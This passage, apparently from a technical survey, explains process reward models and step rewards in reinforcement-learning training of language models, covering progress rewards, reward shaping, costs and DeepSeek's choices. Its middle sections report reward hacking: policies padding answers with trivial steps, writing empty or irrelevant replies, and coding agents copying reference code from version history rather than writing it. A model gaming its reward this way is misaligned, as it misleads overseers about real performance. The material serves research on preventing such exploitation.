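The step rewards add up to −0.4, the last value minus the first (0.1 − 0.5), because the values in between cancel. The third step gets a negative reward because it ruined the attempt, and the fourth gets zero because the attempt was already failing. If the reward were the chance of success itself, rather than the change in it, a step that did nothing after the second one would earn another 0.9.

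Setlur and colleagues measure this chance using a separate model called the prover, written μ, while π is the policy. The prover doesn't have to write the solution. Its role is to show how likely it would be to finish correctly from each point. In the update, a step's score is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where s is the text so far and a is the step. $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's chance of success after the step, which the outcome of the attempt estimates. $A^{\mu}$ is the change in the prover's chance, and α is the mixing weight. If the attempt above fails and α is 5, the four steps score +0.5, +1.5, −4 and 0, while an outcome reward alone would score them all 0.

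The policy can't usefully serve as its own prover. If μ = π, subtracting the usual baseline from the score leaves $(1+\alpha)A^{\pi}$, which is the ordinary outcome update multiplied by a constant. This assumes exact values, so methods that estimate the policy's own advantages more accurately can still make training less noisy.

A very weak prover almost always fails and a very strong one almost always succeeds, whichever step they continue from, so neither can be used to tell which steps help. The researchers illustrate this with a prover that makes K attempts and keeps a correct one if there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability Q, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. Suppose a step raises Q from 0.05 to 0.15. The measured progress, which is the increase in the prover's success probability, is 0.10 for K = 1, 0.29 for K = 4 and 0.19 for K = 32. If the step instead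 raises Q from 0.5 to 0.7, progress falls from 0.20 for K = 1 to 0.05 for K = 4, so extra attempts help less when the policy is stronger.

The theoretical analysis gives an approximate lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. For learning rate η, averaged over states, it is proportional to

$$\eta\,\Big(\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

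The first term is large when the prover distinguishes clearly between the steps the policy tends to write. The second is negative when the prover favours steps that make the policy less likely to reach a correct answer. A good prover therefore doesn't have to be better at mathematics than the policy.

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They estimated success rates by sampling 20 completions from each prefix, collected over 300,000 examples for each base model, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to predict these rates. Using this model during training avoids sampling new completions for every step. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points for the smaller policy and 15 for the larger one, both over 7 points more than with outcome rewards alone. Training with progress rewards also needed only about one sixth as many samples to reach the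 same accuracy as training with outcome rewards alone. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, although both soon became better at solving the problems than the prover was.

These are strong results, but the solutions were at most 512 tokens long, far shorter than those of current reasoning models. The researchers also had no general way to choose a prover as the policy improves. They kept the same prover throughout and suggest that updating it might help.

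Progress rewards don't necessarily help when every attempt fails. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a path-finding puzzle that it never solved. When neither the policy nor the prover succeeds from any point, the chance of success never changes, so every progress reward is zero. The researchers also tried provers that solved 65% and 85% of the puzzles. These gave non-zero rewards for about 50% and 60% of steps, but the policy still failed and often began repeating characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers' solutions were too different from the policy's.

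Adding easier puzzles and training only on outcomes worked, but versions with too few branches or very short paths taught shortcuts that didn't work on the hard version. The finding that progress rewards failed comes from one small model and the researchers' own implementation. Every method succeeded on an easier puzzle that the model initially solved about 20% of the time.

### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

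Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it can change which behaviour earns the most. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in circles instead, because it could keep collecting the extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this problem. A potential function Φ gives each state a number, and the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

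$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a reward of the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best policy unchanged. Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, Φ is a function of the state, and γ is the discount factor. Without further assumptions about the task, adding a reward of any other form can change the best policy. In language-model training, the state is the problem and the text so far. If Φ is the chance of success from that state and γ = 1, F is the progress reward, which is the change in the chance of success after a step.

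*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks of finite length, the guarantee also requires the potential to be zero in every final state. Suppose a fifth step completes the attempt whose chances went from 0.5 to 0.1. That step's shaping reward is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, whether the answer is right or wrong. The attempt's shaping rewards then add up to −0.5, as they would for any other attempt that starts at 0.5, so only the outcome reward affects which of them earns more.

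Three other details can break the guarantee in practice:

- **Discount:** The shaping reward has to use the same discount as the main reward. *SHAPE* (2026) deliberately lowers it for longer segments of reasoning. If Φ is 0.8 and the discount is 0.9, a segment that makes no progress loses 0.08. This encourages shorter reasoning but gives up strict invariance.
- **Updates to the potential:** *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes along with the policy. Later theory allows some changes over time, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that they must follow a specific structure. Keeping the PRM fixed while it scores each rollout at least preserves the cancellation within that rollout.
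- **Normalisation:** GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so *TACO* (2026) treats potential-based shaping as an argument for its reward design, not as a guarantee for the whole training method.

Shaping rewards can also fail to credit individual steps. If GRPO uses one total per solution, the intermediate values cancel, so *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) scores only the finished solution. The values also cancel if each step is credited with all the shaping rewards from that step onward. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, those rewards add up to −Φ(s), where s is the text before the step. This sum is the same for every possible next step, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged.

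Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting a step only with its own progress, so the guarantee doesn't cover their update. With α = 5, a step that raises the prover's chance of a correct answer by 0.2 but lowers the policy's by 0.5 still scores 0.5 more than a step that changes neither.

Preserving the best policy is also the wrong goal if the reasoning itself matters. The bogus pens subtraction always gives the right bill at this price, so a policy that uses it can be optimal under the outcome reward, and shaping that preserves the best policy leaves it optimal. For sound reasoning to earn more reward than the bogus subtraction, the step reward has to change which policies are optimal. Errors in the PRM can then make a worse policy optimal.

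### The settings each design adds

All these designs need a rule for splitting solutions into steps and a way to score each step. The table lists the main choices that each design adds to outcome-supervised training.

| Design | Additional choices | Values in the studies above |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting candidate steps | Candidates per step, maximum steps, rounds of training | 96, 15 and 5 |
| PPO with step rewards | Size of step rewards, how far credit reaches (discount) | PRM scores at the end of each step |
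| GRPO with step scores | Which scores to normalise together, whether later steps count | All steps in 64 solutions, later steps included |
| Mixed reward | Mixing weight, whether to normalise before or after mixing | Vary by method |
| Progress under a prover | Prover, completions per prefix, weight α | 2B or 9B prover, 20 completions, α of 5 or 3 |
| Potential-based shaping | Potential function, discount, final potential | Final potential of 0 for the guarantee |

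A weight chosen for search may be far too low for training. Setlur and colleagues used the same kind of combined score to choose among partial solutions at test time, and an α of 0.5 worked best for both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. In reinforcement learning, the best values were 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. Most values between 0.5 and 6 still improved on outcome rewards alone, so the weight didn't have to be exact.

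## How models exploit step rewards and how training is repaired

Reward hacking is hard to avoid because training against a PRM pushes the policy towards text unlike the PRM's training data. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a PRM has to extrapolate further as the policy changes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Even a PRM that correctly judges nearly all of the starting policy's solutions will overrate some of these texts.

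### Padding a solution with easy steps

The simplest way to exploit a PRM is to write more steps. If the training loop adds up the step scores, four sound steps at 0.9 earn 3.6, while twelve trivial steps at 0.9, such as "12 is also 2 × 6", earn 10.8 without solving anything. If the loop uses the lowest step score instead, both responses earn 0.9, so padding doesn't increase the reward.

Adding an answer checker may not be enough to stop this. If a right answer adds 5 points, the four sound steps and the answer earn 8.6 in total, but ten trivial steps with no answer still earn 9.0.

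In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with these weights, using PPO and a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of MATH problems. Training with the answer checker alone raised this to 30.6%. When they added the PRM's step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data.

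The solutions had become long strings of short steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave some of these only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score added to the response's total, which reached 146.

Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the drop in accuracy, which was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. Gao and colleagues also used artificially padded solutions to test two common remedies for long answers, penalising each step and dividing the reward by the number of steps. With either remedy, a padded solution could still score higher than the original.

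### Limiting what a solution can earn

Gao and colleagues' first repair caps the step scores. For a threshold η, the reward for step k is

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

where $r_k$ is the PRM's score. Any step that scores above η gets zero and any other step gets a penalty, so no amount of padding can earn a positive total.

Their other repair replaces each score with its difference from the next one. In a solution with K steps, the rewards are

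$$r_k - r_{k+1} \ \text{ for } k < K-1, \qquad r_{K-1} \ \text{ for } k = K-1, \qquad 0 \ \text{ for } k = K$$

Adding these up from step k onwards leaves only $r_k$, because the later scores cancel. So each step before the last gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for later steps. A progress reward subtracts the previous score instead of the next one, and adding up progress rewards would usually cancel the step's own score.

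Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the minimum. They multiply each step's score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

$$r_k^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_k$$

With T = 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. The rest of the training code can stay the same because it still adds up rewards, but the sum is now close to the lowest step reward.

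The table shows each rule's total for four texts, with a threshold of 0.9 for the cap and an exact minimum. The scores are invented.

| Text | Step scores | Sum | Cap | Differences | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 0.9 each | 3.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Twelve trivial steps | 0.9 each | 10.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One harmless sentence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Faulty pens solution | 0.98, 0.10, 0.60 | 1.68 | −1.1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

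All three repairs remove the gain from padding, but none of them gives the sound solution a higher reward than the trivial steps. The cap requires choosing a threshold, and it gives one harmless sentence the same reward as a perfect solution. The difference rule has no setting to choose, but a trivial step with a high score still gets as much credit as a useful one. Under the minimum, the harmless sentence gets the highest reward, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The incentive to solve the problem has to come from an answer checker.

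Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on MATH at 30.6% with the answer checker alone, 30.3% with the cap, 30.7% with differences and 31.4% with both. They then tried the combined version on five more models. When each model always chose its most likely next token, the PRM improved on the checker by less than one percentage point for five of the six models and did slightly worse for the other. When the models sampled their answers, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points. The repairs prevented the collapse, but the repaired PRM improved accuracy only slightly over the checker alone.

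### From long answers to empty ones

Using the minimum also changes which steps are penalized. Cheng and colleagues' PRM can give wrong steps negative scores. Suppose it scores the three lines of the faulty pens solution 0.96, −0.80 and 0.20. If the training loop credits each line with the sum of its own score and all later ones, the lines get 0.36, −0.60 and 0.20 before subtracting a baseline. This reinforces the opening line even though the solution then goes wrong. With the minimum, the lines get −0.80, −0.80 and 0.

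Cheng and colleagues saw the consequence in training. Opening steps that planned a solution scored well, while steps that attempted the calculation often contained errors. Because training added up the step scores, the policy learned to describe a method without carrying it out.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM trained on PRM800K. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, below the model's 39.5% before this training. When they used the minimum step reward instead, the best saved version reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training with an answer checker alone. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with only the checker to reach the same accuracy on MATH.

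But the run that used the minimum collapsed too, at step 270. The policy had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing. Because the PRM scores each step without access to the steps that follow, it can give a high score to a harmless line that turns out to be the whole answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a PRM that writes a critique before scoring might avoid this, but they did not test one.

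The policy can also exploit the rule for splitting steps. In one version, the baseline penalized solutions with more steps, even when their total reward was the same. The policy stopped writing the double line breaks that marked step boundaries and produced the whole solution as a single step, so the PRM scored it only once. Calculating the baseline over tokens instead of steps removed this incentive.

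### PRMs under optimisation pressure

Later tests suggest that a PRM can be good at finding errors and still be a poor training target. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. One of the PRMs was Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which had done well on ProcessBench. When the reward was this PRM's lowest step score, the policy reached a perfect reward of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. Its response to every problem was a statement that it would solve the problem step by step.

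This PRM had seemed robust to another attack, in which the researchers searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise its scores for flawed solutions. The best strings didn't raise its scores on new problems. The same search against Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, a smaller PRM, raised its average score for eight flawed solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Another test may explain why the larger PRM gave a high score to an empty promise. Removing the question lowered its scores by only 0.07 on average, which means that much of the score didn't depend on whether the text answered the question.

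Training against the smaller PRM raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Wording therefore accounted for (0.641 − 0.472)/(0.641 − 0.246), or 43%, of the gain.

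The conditions were unusually harsh because the small policy almost never solved competition problems, which left training few right answers to reinforce. Training on easier problems might have produced some real improvement first. The results still show that a policy can earn high scores without giving correct answers.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives evidence that the labels used to train a PRM affect which of its weaknesses a policy finds. The paper repeats Cheng and colleagues' minimum-based training three times for each of three models. Policies trained against a PRM with human labels eventually wrote empty or nearly empty replies, which that PRM scored at about 0.65. Exploitation took longer to appear with the PRM trained without human labels, and two of the three policies finished training with no sign of it. The third learned to write one correct opening step and stop,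 which often scored above 0.95.

The researchers then trained a PRM in the ordinary way on labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. The policy did not go back to giving empty replies, but it wrote complete solutions as a single step. This suggests that the pattern of labels matters more than the training method, though they ran this experiment on only one policy.

### Mixing in checked answers

Adding an answer checker is an obvious repair because it gives no credit for an empty reply. Cheng and colleagues supplied reference answers for a random tenth of their problems and added the checker's reward to the PRM's. Average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.3%, and training was about as stable as with the checker alone. The same mixture did not fix the runs that summed step scores.

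The benefit is inconsistent. When *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* repeated the experiment with its own human-labeled PRM, every model eventually exploited the mixed reward. In one comparison, exploitation began earlier with the checked answers than without them. The researchers suggest that a larger share of checked problems or different weights might help. Mixing rewards requires reference answers and a rule for combining the rewards, and it doesn't correct the PRM's errors on unchecked problems.

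A stricter method lets process scores affect only solutions with right answers. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to score the reasoning in each whole solution as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method normalises the checker's rewards over the whole group and the judge's scores over the correct solutions only, then adds the two advantages. If fewer than two solutions are correct, the judge's scores have no effect.

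For the original group of four attempts at the pens problem, the outcome advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Suppose the judge gives the bogus subtraction 0 and the sound solution 1. Their process advantages are then −1 and +1, so the totals are 0 for the subtraction, +2 for the sound solution and −1 for each wrong answer. Training on this group no longer reinforces the subtraction, and a wrong answer can't earn credit by sounding good.

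A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 51.3% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 46.3% when trained with the checker alone. Multiplying the two rewards before normalising gave only 46.7%. When correct answers were rewarded for length instead of by the judge's scores, accuracy briefly reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%, so longer answers alone do not explain the improvement.

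The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists a related method for programming, in which the process reward depends on the result of running the code.

The method needs a judge and a reference answer for every problem. It also gives up one of the main advantages of step rewards, because training once again gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails. Tan and colleagues graded whole solutions, so they did not test whether the method works as well with separate scores for each step.

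### Retraining the PRM during a run

The repairs so far change how the training loop uses the PRM's scores. Another repair is to retrain the PRM itself on data that include the policy's current outputs. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a failure that occurred without retraining. When an agent was trained with a PRM built from 10,000 rollouts, its process reward on validation data kept rising while its success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that either the policy had moved too far from the PRM's training data or 10,000 rollouts were too few. Retraining addresses the first cause, and a larger initial dataset may be enough for the second.

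*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a policy to write critiques, and at every training iteration updates the scorer that judges their quality. Each iteration first trains the scorer on one part of the data, to match the critiques the policy currently writes, and then uses it to reward critiques on the rest. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts a reward model to the policy's latest responses during PPO, and reports faster training and better results than with a fixed one. That reward model predicts human preferences between whole responses, so the result supports updating the reward model during training, but not specifically for step scores. Cheng and colleagues call alternating between PRM and policy training essential, but did not try it.

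Retraining the reward model requires fresh rollouts, new step labels and a second training process. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this extra work as one reason for avoiding learned rewards. Retraining also can't correct errors that the labeling method repeats. For example, Monte Carlo labeling would mark the pens subtraction as good in every round.

### Warning signs and stopping early

The clearest sign that a model is exploiting step rewards is a PRM score that rises while measured accuracy stays flat or falls. To measure accuracy, a team needs problems with known answers, even if it doesn't use those answers in the reward.

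Response length can also help reveal exploitation, but it may rise or fall. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the number of reasoning steps grew as the policy learned to pad. When Tan and colleagues used their judge as the only reward, accuracy reached 44.0% in the first 300 training steps. Responses then grew much longer while accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, and the reward reached its maximum. With a minimum-based reward, exploitation instead makes responses sharply shorter, while the reward and the policy's distance from its starting point jump.

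When solutions become repetitive, there can be much less warning before training collapses. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM in one of their mixed runs. Long, highly repetitive solutions with right answers began to appear at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. The researchers tried giving repetitive solutions no credit for a right answer, but the policy then repeated itself in different words, which their repetition measure didn't detect.

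Stopping early can preserve the gains made before a collapse. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the human-labeled PRM eventually produced useless replies. But the last versions saved before the collapse averaged 45.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% for policies trained with the answer checker. Early stopping requires a reliable test for choosing between saved copies, and the copies must be frequent. The researchers saved one every 50 steps, and one of their runs still failed before the first save. Early stopping also doesn't fix the PRM, so training can't continue without another repair.

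### Exploiting answer checkers and outcome reward models

Policies can exploit outcome rewards too. Tan and colleagues used a judge that had access to a reference solution and gave each response a single score, yet the policy learned to earn full marks with irrelevant filler. The same judge had agreed with human annotators 91% of the time on 500 responses from the untrained model. Scoring each solution only once prevents the policy from collecting a reward for each extra step, but the policy can still find text that the scorer overrates. Gao and colleagues saw neither such damage nor any benefit when they added an ORM to an answer checker. The ORM probably didn't help because the checker already supplied the information that the ORM predicts.

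An answer checker's weakness is usually in what it leaves unchecked. Cheng and colleagues' checker compared only the answers, so it accepted right answers buried in repetition. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), coding agents found the reference code in the project's version history, downloaded it from GitHub or installed a package that contained it, instead of writing their own code. In response, the researchers blocked network access except to approved services.

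Such loopholes are often easier to repair than a PRM's errors, because an engineer can identify the route and close it. A PRM's weaknesses are spread across a wide range of possible text, so if one phrase is blocked, the policy can still learn to exploit another. Engineers can also address loopholes by grading the agent's reasoning for signs of cheating, but this may teach the model to conceal its intent.

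## What step rewards add to the training system

Before a PRM can score anything, developers have to split solutions into steps, label the steps, and train and test the PRM. While the policy trains, they have to run the PRM alongside it, keep the PRM current, and record which version produced which scores. The table compares the simplest outcome-supervised system, GRPO with an answer checker, to the same system with a PRM added.

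| Part | Checker only | With a PRM | Data | Compute and delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | Yes | Problems to solve | Most of the run's time | Learns whatever the reward favors |
| Reference model | Usually | Usually | None | Reads each solution once | Holds the policy back if it gets too old |
| Answer checker | Yes | Usually | A reference answer or tests for each problem | Little GPU work, but running code can be slow | Accepts a loophole or rejects an unusual format |
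| Step splitter | No | Yes | A rule or examples of good splits | Almost none for a simple rule | Cuts an inference in half |
| Labeling pipeline | No | Yes | Solutions, plus human labels, completions or a judge's verdicts | Often the largest cost before training | Repeats the labeler's mistakes |
| PRM training | No | Yes | Labeled solutions | Hours on a few GPUs in small studies | Scores the answer instead of the reasoning |
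| PRM tests | No | Yes | Solutions with known errors, some from the policy itself | Little compute, but training has to wait | Miss weaknesses that appear only in training |
| Scoring service | No | Yes | Every rollout | One more reading of each solution, or a written critique | Holds up the loop or drops long solutions |
| Refresh schedule | No | Yes | New rollouts with new labels | Repeats labeling, training and testing | Leaves an outdated PRM in place |
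| Version tracking | Checker code only | Yes | Records of the PRM, splitter and scoring rule | Almost none | Mixes scores from different versions |

The checker usually stays in the second system to limit exploitation of the PRM, so a PRM tends to add parts without removing any.

Building a checker can also take significant work. For *DeepSeek-R1*, researchers collected 7,655 programming problems whose original tests were not public. They had a model write programs that generate test inputs, used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and selected tests that known faulty submissions failed. Most of this work is finished once the tests exist, whereas step labels become less relevant as the policy's solutions change.

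In return, developers get a scorer they can use on new problems. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a checker draws on human knowledge through the answer or tests attached to each task, whereas a learned reward model is built from human judgments and can score many tasks.

Mistakes in tracking PRM versions can directly affect what the policy learns. Suppose four equally good solutions would each score 0.7 under an old PRM and 0.8 under its replacement. If the scoring service switches versions halfway through the group, GRPO gives two solutions an advantage of −1 and the other two +1, solely because of the version change. All attempts in a group therefore need scores from the same PRM, with the same splitter and the same rule for combining step scores.

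Interruptions can cause a similar problem. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that restarting interrupted solutions from scratch biases training towards short ones, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption. Its rollout system therefore saves each token as the model writes it and resumes from the saved tokens. A scoring service that times out on long solutions and discards them would probably create the same bias, even if the PRM scored every step correctly.

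### Memory

A PRM that only scores solutions needs its weights in memory and little else. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter PRM takes about 14 GB. Training it with Adam, the usual optimizer, commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB: 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that set the size of the update.

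The table applies these figures to models with 7 billion parameters. It leaves out the memory needed for generation and for activations, which are the intermediate results a model keeps while it computes.

| System | Models in memory | Total |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a checker | Policy in training, frozen reference | 126 GB |
| With a fixed PRM | The same, plus a PRM that only scores | 140 GB |
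| With a PRM trained alongside | The same, plus a PRM in training | 238 GB |

A process reward model (PRM) the same size as the policy adds 11% to the basic system's memory use if it stays fixed, and 89% if it is trained alongside the policy. A 72-billion-parameter PRM, like the larger one that Zhang and colleagues released, needs 144 GB just to score steps, which is more than everything else in the basic system combined.

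These models don't all have to occupy GPU memory at once. The training system behind *DeepSeek-R1* works in phases, and after each phase it moves that phase's models to ordinary memory or disk. This lowers peak GPU memory use but adds time for moving the weights. One phase already loads a reward model and the reference model to process finished solutions, so a PRM would have fit naturally there, though it would still have needed the step labels, the tests and the refresh schedule.

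Using PPO instead of GRPO adds a value network to training, which takes another 112 GB of memory if it has 7 billion parameters. It also adds a setting that must be chosen carefully, λ, which controls how much the advantage relies on the value network's estimates. In a comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of 0.95, but nearly caught up when the researchers raised λ to 1, which gives actual rewards more weight. They argue that a value network does poorly on long reasoning because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written. A PRM that predicts the final answer from a partial solution has the same problem.

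### Time in the training loop

Comparing final answers takes almost no time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives timings for two models trained with checkable rewards. Calculating the rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 updates, or about 0.07 seconds per update. For the 8-billion-parameter model, generating solutions took 37% of the time, training the policy took 22%, and calculating the probabilities of tokens in finished solutions took 16%. Calculating these probabilities took 28% of the time for the 30-billion-parameter model.

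That last task roughly indicates how long a one-pass PRM would take, because both run finished text through a model. This step takes a smaller share of the update time as reasoning gets longer, because a model processes a finished solution in one pass but generates it one token at a time. In a later stage of the same project, generation took 81% of the time in a typical update for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. A one-pass PRM of similar size would probably have made those updates only modestly longer.

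Some of that time can overlap with generation. The larger model's solutions averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and delayed the rest. A PRM on its own GPUs could score the finished solutions while the long ones are still being generated. DeepSeek's system already runs rule-based checks during generation. These checks don't need GPU memory but can be slow. GRPO still can't calculate a group's advantages until every attempt in the group has been scored.

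A PRM that writes critiques adds much more to the training system. Most of ThinkPRM's critiques were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. A critique of that length for a 3,700-token solution would increase the number of generated tokens by 27% to 135%.

The compute needed for step rewards also grows with the number of steps. *PAIR* (2026) estimates it for an agent trained on groups of four attempts with up to 10 turns each, which requires up to 20,000 step scores over 500 updates. At half a second per score, an LLM judge would need about 2.8 GPU-hours. Sampling four further attempts from every step would take tens to over a hundred GPU-hours. A larger run, with 32 problems per update and groups of eight, needs about 770,000 scores, which would take the judge about 108 GPU-hours at the same speed.

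Training the PRM during the run can slow the loop far more than scoring does. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares ordinary GRPO with PRIME, a method that keeps updating its PRM as the policy learns. The paper breaks down the average time per update as follows.

| Seconds per update | GRPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
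| Generating solutions | 195.7 | 210.8 |
| Rewards and advantages | 0.07 | 475.1 |
| Updating parameters | 76.4 | 381.9 |
| Total | 272.3 | 1,068.0 |

PRIME took almost four times as long. Most of the difference came from reward and advantage calculations, but updating parameters also took five times as long. A different implementation might reduce both, so the factor of four applies to this setup and not to PRMs in general.

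Step rewards can also add very little overhead when they don't require a large scorer. *SAPO* (2026) trains a model to recommend products and gives rewards at three positions in each output. The rewards added 0.54 seconds to an update, or 0.63% of its duration, and barely changed memory use. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses a reward model's gradients to assign credit to individual tokens and reports 5.7% to 9.1% more total GPU time than GRPO. Neither system needs all the parts in the first table, so their low overheads don't apply to an ordinary PRM.

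Slower updates can still save time overall if the policy needs fewer of them. *Back on Track* (2026) tested process rewards on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. In code generation, its most compute-intensive setting, each update took longer than with the outcome-based method, but the policy reached a higher reward in less time. The comparison measured reward during training, so it is weaker evidence about how well the final model solves new problems.

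### DeepSeek-R1's decision against learned rewards

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek made the most influential decision to avoid this extra machinery when it developed DeepSeek-R1. It used no learned reward model, either outcome or process, for reasoning tasks. It trained the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with two rule-based rewards. One checked the answer or ran tests on the code, and the other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.

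*DeepSeek-R1* lists two problems specific to PRMs. Small steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labeling is hard to scale. The paper also lists problems that apply to any learned reward, namely reward hacking and the resources and complexity that retraining adds.

The researchers did find PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but in their training experiments the benefit was small compared with the added computation. They don't give figures for these experiments and caution that their failures don't prove the approach can't work.

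DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the outcome-only run, trained on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An earlier version of the report gave the final figure as 71.0%. During training, the model began to check and revise its work more often, although the training did not specifically reward those steps.

This result shows that a strong base model can learn long reasoning from rule-based rewards alone, but DeepSeek did not publish a matching run with a good PRM, so we can't tell how much one would have added. The base model was unusually capable, with 671 billion parameters. When DeepSeek tried the same kind of training on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, AIME accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

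The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which the researchers price at 202,000 dollars. A scorer that slowed training by 10% would have added about 20,000 dollars. That is small compared with the engineering work and the risk of ruining a run, so reward hacking and the extra complexity were probably stronger reasons not to use one than the price of scoring. But if a slowdown like PRIME's made the run four times as long, it would cost about 800,000 dollars.

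DeepSeek did use reward models later in DeepSeek-R1's training, to score helpfulness and harmlessness, which a program can't easily check. It saw reward hacking again there: the helpfulness reward rose while performance on programming competitions fell. DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of the reinforcement learning data because it was hard to determine whether a proof was correct.

### A trained verifier for proofs

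Ten months after releasing DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek built a system around a learned reward to train a model to write proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Most proofs have no final number to compare with a known answer, and even when a problem has one, the right number doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The objections to a learned reward still applied, but without a checker, the alternative was no automatic reward.

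They began with 17,503 competition problems that asked for proofs. A model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, which reads a proof, lists any problems and gives a score. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the main part of its reward was

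$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The verifier can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it invents the errors it lists. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final grades, so part of the rise could come from flaws it failed to detect.

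The proof writer, or generator, also had to assess its own proof. If $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ is the reward for the self-assessment, the generator's total is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

provided that the response has the required format. $R_Z$ depends on whether the generator predicts the verifier's score and whether its analysis is sound. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator identifies what is wrong with it, and nothing if the generator calls it perfect. The generator does best by finding and fixing errors before it finishes.

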